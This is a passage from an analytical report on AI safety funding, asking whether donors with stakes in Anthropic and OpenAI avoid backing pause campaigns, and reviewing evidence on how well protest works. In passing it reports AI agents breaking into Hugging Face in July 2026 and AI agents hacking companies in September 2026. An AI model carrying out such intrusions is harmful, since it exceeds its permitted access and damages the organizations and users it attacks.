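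Campos and Schiff also explain why a bias would be hard to spot. Nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented, so funders rely on indirect signs of success, and they choose those signs based on the strategy they already believe in. A funder who leaned slightly toward Anthropic's worldview would therefore rarely encounter evidence that corrected the bias.

### Tallinn's record

Tallinn is the best counterexample to the idea that AI investors won't support restrictions on AI. He says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that founders of prominent AI companies have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have started without him, and that the richer he gets, the more he can give away. He accepts that critics have a fair point and says the risk of seeming to approve of Anthropic made him hesitate at the time. He also admits that shares in private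 companies are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI is very close.

In 2023 Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that his plan to displace "money that doesn't care" had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. So he was asking a company he partly owned to stop its main work.

His giving supports the same conclusion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the maximum it had planned. PauseAI, its German chapter and Humans in Control account for about 2.4% of that. This share is small, but it is more than 20 times the share that the round's mass mobilization grants make up of all large funders' expected 2026 giving.

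Some of the credit belongs to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside assessors, who can depart from Tallinn's priorities, a sensible arrangement for a donor with a conflict of interest. Moskovitz's share is harder to interpret because the fund's call for applications named Tallinn as the round's funder and set out his priorities. Moskovitz's money may have gone to PauseAI through a process that someone else had shaped.

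A subtler charge is that donors who own AI shares prefer restrictions the companies can tolerate. One critic told Tallinn that certified data centers, speed limits and a global off-switch were so complicated that AI companies could go along with them for a while and then undermine them. The critic wanted him to pay for local campaigns against data centers instead. Tallinn replied that his list of priorities was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he passed the criticism to the people drafting it. The large recommendation for PauseAI counts against this charge, because PauseAI's central demand is about as blunt as a restriction can be.

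### Elmore's allegation

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US alleges that Open Philanthropy lied to her about why it refused to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a cause to campaign for. She says that the reasons it gave her in 2023 were nonsensical, and alleges that its real reason was to serve Anthropic's interests.

Elmore's post quotes nothing from the exchange and doesn't explain how she learned the motive. Open Philanthropy's staff had publicly given other reasons, chiefly that calling for a pause might backfire with experts. One reader pointed out that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a decision that nearly went the other way. Elmore also said that her group has many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, has close ties to both, so her complaint is about one funder and can't easily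 be extended to Anthropic's investors in general.

Alexander Berger, who has run Coefficient Giving since 2023, has rejected a broader version of the charge. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked him about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it was "definitely not", and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The question was about that rivalry, so his denial doesn't address what Elmore says happened in 2023.

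Deliberately protecting Anthropic would be an odd choice for someone who takes extinction seriously. If a donor plans to give away $1 billion in AI shares and a pause would cut their value by 60%, charities would lose $600 million. If the donor thinks the same pause would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the world's 8 billion people, at a cost of $7.50 each. Few charities can save lives nearly as cheaply. If a campaign grant made a pause only slightly more likely, the expected cost and benefit would shrink by the same proportion.

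The calculation is different for a donor who thinks a pause would do no good. That donor has both an honest reason and a financial one to refuse, and an outsider can't tell which came first. A conflict of interest could do the most damage here, because people tend to find arguments convincing when the conclusion suits them. The donor might be biased in this way without lying or ever noticing it.

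### What Anthropic's stock listing could change

The conflict will probably grow. Smith cites an estimate that the stock listings that Anthropic and OpenAI planned for late 2026 would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckons that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. All of this depends on the listings going ahead and on share prices afterwards.

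Much of the new money would come from people who built AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*, Anthropic staff have pledged shares alongside the founders. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this giving. Coefficient already works for many donors. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than herself and Moskovitz.

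An adviser that hopes to win Anthropic's staff as clients has a reason not to fund a campaign against their employer, and this incentive is separate from Coefficient's own shares. Nobody has shown that it has influenced a grant, and Berger says Coefficient has basically no idea how much these donors will give through it, since they are many separate individuals. Some of them may also want a pause. People who work on AI safety at Anthropic have thought about the danger more than most, and once they have sold their shares, their giving no longer depends on the company's success.

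Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought Redwood in to help. Coefficient is evidently willing to pay for people who examine AI companies, but Redwood was working at OpenAI's request. The grant is therefore weak evidence of whether Coefficient would pay for a campaign that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to stop.

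A pause campaign that depended on gifts of AI shares would lose income if it succeeded, because a pause would lower the value of those shares. It could reduce this problem by asking donors to sell the shares before they give.

### The campaigns' own rules

Campaign groups also have to decide whether to take this money. PauseAI UK, like Humans in Control, accepts gifts from AI company employees. Its director, Joseph Miller, thinks it is at least plausible that some jobs at AI companies help the cause, and says his opinion of a donor's job doesn't matter if the donor's motives are pure.

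PauseAI UK's checks depend on the size of the gift:

- **Above £1,000**, it asks for the donor's name, email address and country of residence, and runs a quick check for sanctions, political office and notoriety.
- **Above £10,000**, it also asks for the donor's nationality, where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for anyone else, and whether the donor has major financial interests in AI. Index funds and other broad holdings don't count.

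The board then decides whether to accept. A large stake in AI usually wouldn't rule a donor out, but Miller worries about stakes that might push the group toward a particular strategy, such as attacking Anthropic and leaving OpenAI alone. Gifts from such donors must come without conditions, and the group will return the money if the donor tries to influence its strategy. It applies similar checks to advisers who recommend gifts, since a big adviser can often find a donor willing to give.

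The group knows who its donors are but lets them stay anonymous to the public. Miller would prefer full disclosure, but says much of the available funding comes only on condition of anonymity. Some donors work at an AI company and fear it would retaliate, and others support think tanks that don't want to be associated with protesters. Miller finds it a bit embarrassing that a group trying to make a pause respectable has donors who won't publicly say they support one.

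The anonymity also weakens any argument based on published grants. Some AI company staff may already be paying for pause campaigns, in which case the public record makes people whose wealth comes from AI look more hostile to the campaigns than they are.

### Researchers choosing researchers

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed for lack of money, so he has his own quarrel with the funders. He thinks they neglect advocacy because they used to be researchers. In 2025 he counted the backgrounds of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants.

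He worked from LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including in a job where they tried to persuade others to adopt a political position. Policy research at a Washington think tank didn't qualify. He counted borderline cases as half an expert, and people with about a year of political experience as 15% of one. He also counted some people partly as researchers.

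| Main background | People | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **31** | **5** | **19** |

That makes 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. Green-Lowe compared this with the similar ratio he had estimated for US AI governance as a whole and concluded that grantmakers fund the kind of work they know.

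The ratio would fall to 2.2 if all five borderline cases counted only as advocacy experts, and rise to 8.6 if they all counted only as researchers. Researchers outnumber advocacy experts either way, so the imbalance is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The count includes posts that Longview had advertised but not yet filled, and leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous assessors.

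Showing that the imbalance affected funding is much harder. Green-Lowe had no comparison group, such as climate funders with more former campaigners on their staff. A funder that had already decided to support research would also hire researchers, so the decision to fund research may explain the staffing. The experts he wants are mostly people who know Congress, and they may like marches even less than researchers do. Trevor Levin's warning about radical demands came partly from watching what works in Washington. If funders had employed more former lobbyists, they might have saved the Center for AI Policy and still given PauseAI nothing.

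In a later comment, Green-Lowe said the most important part of the story of his center's closure was that a colleague had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders read far too much into it. So even he doesn't blame the closure mainly on the funders' careers.

He sent his draft to all five funders a week before publishing. Several corrected errors, but in his view none answered the main criticism. One grant manager objected that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. The funders had begun to recruit such people. Open Philanthropy advertised for one or two policy advisors from a range of political backgrounds to join an eleven-person team. It expected those who focused on grants to direct $10 million to $30 million each.

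Grantmakers' limited time is another possible explanation for the neglect of small groups. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is at least about $17 million each a year. A volunteer group that needs $200,000 may take as long to assess as an institute that needs $5 million, so a busy grantmaker could neglect protest groups without disliking them.

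### How foundations have treated other movements

Sociologists who studied the American civil rights movement would have expected this kind of reluctance, whatever the funders' financial interests or backgrounds. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert traced foundation grants to the movement from the 1950s to 1980. They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest, seldom started it, and gave largely to professional and moderate organizations. Jenkins and Eckert called this "channeling", a milder charge than saying that foundations bought the movement off.

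*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) covers the outside income of seven civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. As radical groups grew and riots spread, white donors gave more to the moderates. The annual budget of the National Urban League, among the most moderate of the seven, grew from about $325,000 to about $6.1 million in the 1960s. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had organized sit-ins and voter registration, lost many of its white supporters after it took up Black Power in 1966.

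Funders can also change what a group works on. Megan Ming Francis calls this movement capture in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). Her example is the NAACP, a civil rights organization that put much of its effort in the 1920s into stopping lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, cared more about education and labor, and offered the NAACP $100,000 for a legal campaign. Much of the money never arrived after the 1929 crash, but Francis argues that the offer helped move the NAACP toward education.

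That campaign eventually led to the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law throughout the 1930s, and its leader, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the Garland Fund's board, so he may have influenced the funder too. Still, the case shows how a sympathetic donor can shift a movement's priorities without opposing any of its aims.

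The pattern fits AI safety only in part, because the funding came before the protests. Open Philanthropy had been making AI safety grants for years when PauseAI held its first protest in 2023, so it can't have chosen professional groups in reaction to the protesters. Campos and Schiff describe a field that began with researchers and a few rich donors and treated AI risk as a technical problem. People who expect computer science to solve the problem have little use for mass mobilization. Climate and animal welfare campaigners, by contrast, presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do.

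The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Campos and Schiff report that large funders quickly increased their grants for AI policy after ChatGPT and the pause letter made the subject famous. The sociologists might have predicted this, but ChatGPT alone could have caused the increase. The Future of Life Institute preferred professional organizers when it offered money for public campaigns. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round gave far more to PauseAI, which holds protests, than to Humans in Control, which has a professional staff and a quieter approach.

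Even if the funders' grants fit Francis's account perfectly, their motives would remain unclear. A foundation might choose moderate groups to tame a movement, because it thinks those groups achieve more, or because they answer emails and file accounts on time. Francis's practical lesson for campaigners is that the terms of a grant matter. General support, the kind recommended for PauseAI, gives a donor less power over a group's priorities than a project grant does, at least until the donor decides whether to renew.

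### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Funders' future choices could distinguish these explanations better than arguments about their character can. If Coefficient paid for quiet lobbying for a treaty to halt AI development but still refused to pay for marches, that would suggest it objects to the tactic, as its staff say, since either could put Anthropic out of business. If it paid for marches about child safety but for nothing that might stop Anthropic's research, Elmore's suspicion would be much more plausible. Its response to a campaign aimed only at Anthropic's competitors would be another useful test.

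The stock listings will let donors sell Anthropic shares that they have been unable to sell. If those who sell become friendlier to pause campaigns than those who keep their shares, financial interests probably mattered. Donors who already favor a pause might sell sooner, however, so it would help to know their views before the listings. Green-Lowe's theory can be tested by checking whether grants to campaigns rise as funders hire people with political experience.

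Some weak evidence comes from people who share the funders' outlook but mostly don't share their investments. In 2024, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people in AI safety, voted on which charities should receive a shared pot of donations. PauseAI US ranked high but narrowly missed getting any money. Elmore thinks younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, and that the resistance comes from a core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. This split fits her explanation, but the core community also knows more about the groups asking for money and may have turned them down for that reason.

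Written criteria would help more than any of this. Green-Lowe used to run competitions for homelessness grants in which a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants could see how they had scored and why. Nobody can score a reduction in extinction risk that way, but a funder could say in advance how many volunteers a campaign should keep for a year, or how many legislators it should persuade to sponsor a bill. If a campaign met those targets and the funder still refused to support it, the funder would have to give a different reason.

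## What research on protest shows

Large nonviolent protests have sometimes won votes and changed opinions. The best evidence comes from the American Tea Party rallies of 2009. There is less evidence that protest changes laws, and a study of more recent American protests found that most changed very little. None of this research measured what a donor gets for funding a protest.

### Why cause is hard to establish

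People tend to protest where many of their neighbors already agree with them. If a county with big marches later votes for the marchers' cause, the marches may have won those votes, or opinion there may have been shifting anyway and led to both.

Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protests, cites a finding in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) that US states with more of these protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, after allowing for residents' ideology. The number of environmental lobbying groups made no significant difference. The protests may not have caused the lower emissions, because people who worry about the climate may both march more and burn less fuel, and a measure of their ideology captures only part of that worry. The finding is therefore not a clear reason for a donor to fund marches instead of lobbyists.

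Researchers can't assign protests to counties at random, so they use rain to estimate the effect of protests on voting. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains in a county on a given day is unrelated to the county's politics. So they compare counties that were equally likely to have rain on the day of a protest. If the dry counties later vote differently from the rainy ones, their larger protests are the likely cause.

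This works only if rain on the day of the protest affects later votes solely through the protest. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies that used weather and found 194 potential violations of this kind of assumption, many of them big enough to overturn published results. A useful check is whether rain on other days also predicts the outcome. If it does, something besides the protest probably links rain to votes.

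### The Tea Party rallies

The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people went to its rallies across the United States. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,758 counties, 588 of which had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day.

Rain cut attendance at the rallies roughly in half. In the November 2010 midterms, the Republican vote share was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties that had stayed dry on the day of the rallies than in comparable counties where it had rained. Democrats got about as many votes in both, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republican voters more than they converted Democrats.

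Dry weather raised attendance by 0.082% of a county's population and Republican votes by 1.04% of its population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives between 12 and 13 extra votes for each extra protester, with a margin of error from about 4 votes to about 21. Dry rallies may also have been more enjoyable and easier for reporters to cover, so crowd size may not explain all of the extra votes.

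House members whose districts had stayed dry also took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored in 2010. Democratic members from those districts were about nine percentage points more likely to retire. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no overall effect as large.

"Do Political Protests Matter?" argues that the 2009 Tea Party rallies probably didn't work just by telling politicians what voters thought. Rain changed turnout for reasons unrelated to voters' opinions, and the effect on legislators hadn't faded a year later. The paper suggests instead that people met at the rallies and went on to form local groups. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more local organizers in 2010, and roughly twice the turnout at that year's rallies. If that explanation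 is right, a donor should care less about the march itself than about whether anyone follows up with the people who came.

The Tea Party also fits poorly with Leicht's argument that politicians discount movements that donors build. Two of its main national organizations, Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, had wealthy backers, and members of Congress responded to the rallies anyway.

### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

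Protest can very quickly make the public see an issue as important. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) reports that the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as fast. Wasow found that days with more nonviolent protest tended to precede days with more front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, so the protesters weren't simply following the politicians.

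He argues that protesters' tactics determine what the coverage is about. Articles on nonviolent protests used words like "march" and "rights" more often, even when the police had attacked the protesters. When protesters were violent, the articles focused more on riots and policing.

Votes followed a similar pattern. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 points in counties within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest, compared with similar counties farther away. Violent protests broke out in many cities in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Because rain made protests less likely, Wasow used differences in rainfall to estimate their effect. He found that they cut the Democratic share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby counties that were at least 90% white. Comparisons that didn't use rainfall showed a loss of less than 2 points.

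Even the smaller loss might have changed the outcome of the 1968 election. Wasow simulated that election 10,000 times without those protests, assuming that each protest had lowered the Democratic vote by about 2 points in surrounding counties. Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

The evidence that violence backfired is stronger than the evidence that nonviolence helped, because Wasow had no rain test for the nonviolent protests. In *Civil Rights Protests and Election Outcomes*, Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2023) call his result for nonviolent protests a correlation and offer their own test. In May 1968, the Poor People's Campaign sent six bus caravans to Washington, holding peaceful rallies along the way. Anderson and colleagues compared the 68 counties where the buses stopped with other counties, before and after the rallies. On average, the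 rallies made no detectable difference to the next two congressional elections. But in the South, Democrats lost votes, perhaps because the rallies reminded white voters of the party's alliance with civil rights leaders.

Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025) found in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* that violent protests drew public disapproval but also got a policy response. Even if violence were acceptable, that trade-off would be a poor one for a campaign that needs voters' goodwill for years.

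### What the reviews conclude

In 2022, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, published its *Protest Outcomes Literature Review*. The review reports moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion, public debate and voting, and mixed evidence that it affects policy. It estimates typical shifts of 2–5% in votes and up to 10% in opinion. A reader of *Protest Movements: How Effective Are They?*, the lab's summary of its work, objected that the lab had graded evidence by the number of studies in favor. This is a serious problem, since ten studies with the same flaw are no better than one. The lab accepted part of the criticism.

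In *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens then reviewed the studies again by a stricter standard. He excluded laboratory experiments, because what people say after reading about a protest may not match how they vote, and studies that showed only a correlation. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

| Protest | Method | Reported result | Dickens's decision |
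|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain | More Republican votes | Accepted |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | More support for environmental spending, fewer birth defects a decade later | Accepted |
| Women's March, 2017 | Several kinds of weather | More votes for women candidates | Accepted with some caution, because rain alone didn't predict attendance |
| Violent protests, 1968 | Rain | Fewer Democratic votes | Accepted, but analyzed separately |
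| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain | More Democratic votes | Rejected, because rain at other times also predicted the vote |
| Nonviolent civil rights protests, 1960s | Matched counties | More Democratic votes | Rejected as a correlation |
| Ku Klux Klan activity | Comparison of counties | More Republican votes in the long run | Rejected as a correlation |
| Protests in 30 European countries | Comparison of countries | Governing parties lost more votes, but only in Western Europe during hard times | Rejected as a correlation |

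The Black Lives Matter study shows why Dickens was so strict. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, found that the protests after George Floyd's murder raised the Democratic vote in 2020. Klein Teeselink and Melios also tested nine periods when few of the protests took place, and found that rain predicted the vote in six of them, including one a month before the protests began. They suggested that a wet June often follows a wet April, which would explain the pattern without undermining the result. Dickens thought this explanation was possible but not convincing enough.

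When he pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results, each extra 1% of the population at a protest was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points in the share of the vote. In case researchers had left similar studies that found no effect unpublished, he added one imaginary study with a result of zero for each real one. The estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

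Dickens still put the chance that protests work, in some contexts, at 90%. He thought Social Change Lab had overrated several studies but that its overall conclusions were about right. That is a fair reading of the studies he accepted, but there are only four, and all concern famous events. Protests that worked are more likely to be remembered, and therefore more likely to be studied.

*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), which Dickens didn't cover, avoids this problem. It uses a database of nearly all U.S. protests from 2017 to 2022 to study 14 waves of protest, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. It tracks internet searches, surveys, elections and legislation before and after each wave. The protests caused a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on the other outcomes.

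The exception was Black Lives Matter, which increased both support for Democrats and legislation on racial issues. So the protests may have mattered even if Dickens was right to reject the rainfall study. Gethin and Pons suggest that rule-breaking protests achieve more than orderly ones. They also found that protests generally don't cause a backlash unless they turn violent, though Dolan (2026), in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, describes a brief one in 2020.

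The lawful, well-organized protests that foundations would find easiest to fund are the kind that Gethin and Pons found had very little effect. But their method might miss slow effects. The Tea Party's local groups had a year and a half to grow before the election, and the Earth Day researchers looked for results over two decades.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a pause campaign is the American nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held ballots on it.

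The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate voted down a similar one that October. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against an opponent who supported it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union adopted a freeze. But Reagan had begun to speak more warmly about arms control, and in 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles.

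Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the world's antinuclear movements, argues that protest in the United States and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating. Others think Reagan's military buildup forced the Soviets to bargain. A third explanation is Gorbachev, who inherited a weak economy when he came to power in 1985 and had good reasons to cut military spending. Reagan had also long disliked nuclear weapons. The timing favors the explanations that involve Gorbachev, because the freeze campaign was well past its peak when the treaty was signed. Protest may still have made Reagan more willing to negotiate once Gorbachev took power.

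The movement drew large crowds, had popular support and won at the ballot box, but it didn't get the halt it wanted. It may have helped to produce the 1987 treaty, which was valuable even though the movement hadn't asked for it. This record is therefore more encouraging for a donor who would value other gains than for one who only wants a halt.

### The climate bill of 2009–10

The campaign for a US climate law had plenty of money and expertise but no mass base. In June 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits, but the Senate never voted on it.

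In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure of cap-and-trade legislation in 2010 partly on its supporters' strategy. Large environmental groups had negotiated the bill's main ideas with major corporations and used advertising to show that the public approved. They had no network of organized supporters in the states and districts of wavering legislators. Meanwhile, the Tea Party was pulling Republicans to the right. Skocpol compared this with the campaign for health care reform, which had organizers in many states and won in March 2010 under the same president and Congress.

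Research on the Tea Party supports part of Skocpol's account, because House members moved to the right where the rallies were larger. The comparison with health care is weaker. Barack Obama put health care first, and critics such as the climate writer Joe Romm thought Skocpol should have blamed him more for not fighting harder for the climate bill. Unemployment was near 10%, a bad time to ask voters to accept higher energy prices. The bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, where several Democrats came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry.

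Her explanation has another difficulty. Health care reform offered insurance to people who knew they lacked it, whereas the climate bill imposed costs right away and its main benefits were decades off. Perhaps the environmental groups had no mass base because such a law is hard to organize people around. If so, a different strategy might not have saved the bill, and a pause on AI would be hard to organize people around for the same reason.

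### What carries over to AI

Dickens notes that the protests in his review were all large, nationwide and American, and that their demands can't have been far outside the mainstream. The Tea Party held more than 500 rallies in a single day, and average attendance in counties that had one was about 815, nearly three times that of PauseAI's largest demonstration. Madestam and colleagues think newspapers cover a rally only if it is large enough to be newsworthy. If they are right, a protest one-tenth the size of another may have less than one-tenth of its effect.

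The harms were also more familiar than those of superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Tea Party supporters paid taxes every year, and people at the first Earth Day could see the smog. Future dangers can also lead to large protests, as when the nuclear freeze movement drew a million people who feared a war that hadn't happened, though it helped that they had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for. Someone who turns out to vote because of AI may find that both candidates say much the same about it, in which case the extra vote puts no pressure on either.

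AI campaigners are better placed than the Tea Party was in one respect. The rallies of 2009 seem to have won votes mainly by getting people who already agreed to turn out. Most voters already want AI developed more carefully, so a campaign that worked the same way would have many people to draw on. Social Change Lab is also hopeful, and argued in a 2025 report that movements may suit AI because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

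A bigger worry is how long protest takes to change policy. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed the public's mind quickly. But the main campaign committee was founded in 1787, and Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. The Tea Party went from its first national rallies to a landslide in only 19 months, but it was opposing the president's party in a midterm election, when voters usually turn against that party anyway.

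### What a $1 million grant might buy

Suppose a donor has $1 million and wants Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI. The donor can give it to a campaign or to experts who brief legislators. Apart from the 12 votes per protester, the numbers here are invented:

- The campaign hires ten organizers for a year at $100,000 each, including expenses.
- Each organizer brings 200 people to rallies who would otherwise have stayed at home, or 2,000 people in total.
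- There is a 25% chance that these rallies work as well as the Tea Party's did, with 12 votes for each extra person, and a 75% chance that they win no votes at all.
- Every 1,000 votes raise the chance of the law by 0.01 percentage points, so a million votes would raise it by 10 points.
- The same $1 million spent on experts would raise the chance of the law by 0.02 points.

The campaign can then expect 2,000 × 12 × 25%, or 6,000 votes. That raises the chance that the law passes by 0.06 points, three times as much as the experts would. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

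| Assumption changed | Campaign adds | Experts add | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 points | 0.02 points | Campaign |
| Organizers bring half as many people | 0.03 points | 0.02 points | Campaign |
| The chance of matching the Tea Party is 10% | 0.024 points | 0.02 points | Campaign, barely |
| A 2% chance of violence that costs the cause 240,000 votes | 0.012 points | 0.02 points | Experts |
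| Votes have a tenth as much influence on Congress | 0.006 points | 0.02 points | Experts |

Even a small risk of violence is enough to reverse the answer, which is a good reason to fund only groups that can enforce nonviolence. But the answer depends most on how much votes influence Congress. If they count for as much as the example first assumed, the campaign is the better grant whenever its rallies have more than about an 8% chance of matching the Tea Party's. If votes count for a tenth as much, that chance has to be above 83%, which is too high to believe on the present evidence.

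Research on protest does little to settle how much influence votes have. House members voted differently after the Tea Party rallies, but the nuclear freeze movement won ballot measures in nine states and still didn't get a freeze. The estimated effect of expert briefings is just as uncertain. If Congress will never pass a strong law without pressure from voters, $1 million of briefings alone might add almost nothing, and the campaign could be the better grant even if votes have only a tenth of the assumed influence.

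## What public campaigns on AI have achieved

Public campaigns on advanced AI have drawn plenty of attention since 2023 and gained some access to legislators, but nobody has traced a binding rule on AI developers to any of them. Only the local campaigns against data centers have clearly produced binding decisions. These campaigns grew largely without AI safety money, and most of their participants want something other than safer AI.

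Public campaigns can win attention (news coverage, signatures and crowds), access (legislators meet campaigners or publicly back their demand), or a change in the law (developers have to obey a new rule). Campaign groups tend to report these results together. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), for example, lists both 110 supportive UK lawmakers and videos on channels with more than 20 million subscribers.

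| Campaign | Size | Demand | Furthest traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety promises, 2025 | A few dozen protesters | Prompt publication of safety tests | Access: 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of signatures | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Attention: a US bill cites it |
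| London march, February 28, 2026 | 300 to 500 | Company leaders' public support for a pause | Attention |
| San Francisco march, July 2026 | Low hundreds | A halt to AI development | Attention |
| London march, November 21, 2026 | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | A pause and international rules | Attention |
| London march, December 5, 2026 | Hundreds | Democratic control of AI | Attention |
| ControlAI in the UK, since December 2024 | More than 160 meetings | Binding regulation, later a ban on superintelligence | Access: 125 signatures and a backbench bill |
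| Opposition to data centers | Local groups in many US states | A stop to particular projects | Law: local bans and a one-year halt to some permits in New York |

### The protests

Attendance at AI protests has grown from almost nothing. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants. Future Humanism reports that a few dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind's offices in June 2025.

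That 2025 protest had an unusually precise demand. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they test their most advanced models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information until weeks later. PauseAI called this a broken promise, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Sixty signatures is a lot for such a small protest, and the narrow demand probably helped, since politicians could sign without taking a view on extinction. But there is no public evidence that Google changed its practice because of the letter.

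Some other activists went on hunger strike to be harder to ignore. Michael Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, so he fasted outside DeepMind for a week in 2025. Others fasted in the Bay Area and India. The strikes got press coverage, but no company agreed to stop.

PauseAI (2026) put attendance at the February 28, 2026, march through London's King's Cross at more than 300 people. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) put it at up to 500, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put it at "thousands". PauseAI helped organize the march and had no reason to undercount it, so the lower figures are more believable.

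The organizers of the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco on March 21 planned to march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but the protest's turnout and results are poorly documented. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a later march there in July and estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds", more than he had expected.

PauseAI described its London march of November 21 as its largest so far. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds of marchers. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both reported about 1,000. The higher figure would put the march slightly above the average county's turnout for the Tea Party rallies of 2009, but those rallies were held in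 hundreds of places on one day.

The November march also offers some evidence on whether a crisis can build a movement. Da Rui and Fournes wanted money for organizers so that PauseAI would be ready when a shocking event brought in volunteers. In September 2026, after news that AI agents had hacked companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot. Even if only 20,000 signed up, and all 1,000 of the November marchers were among them, 19 out of 20 did not march. Many of them probably live far from London, and someone who won't march may still write to their MP. But signing up online is easy, and the surge has not yet produced a march of comparable size.

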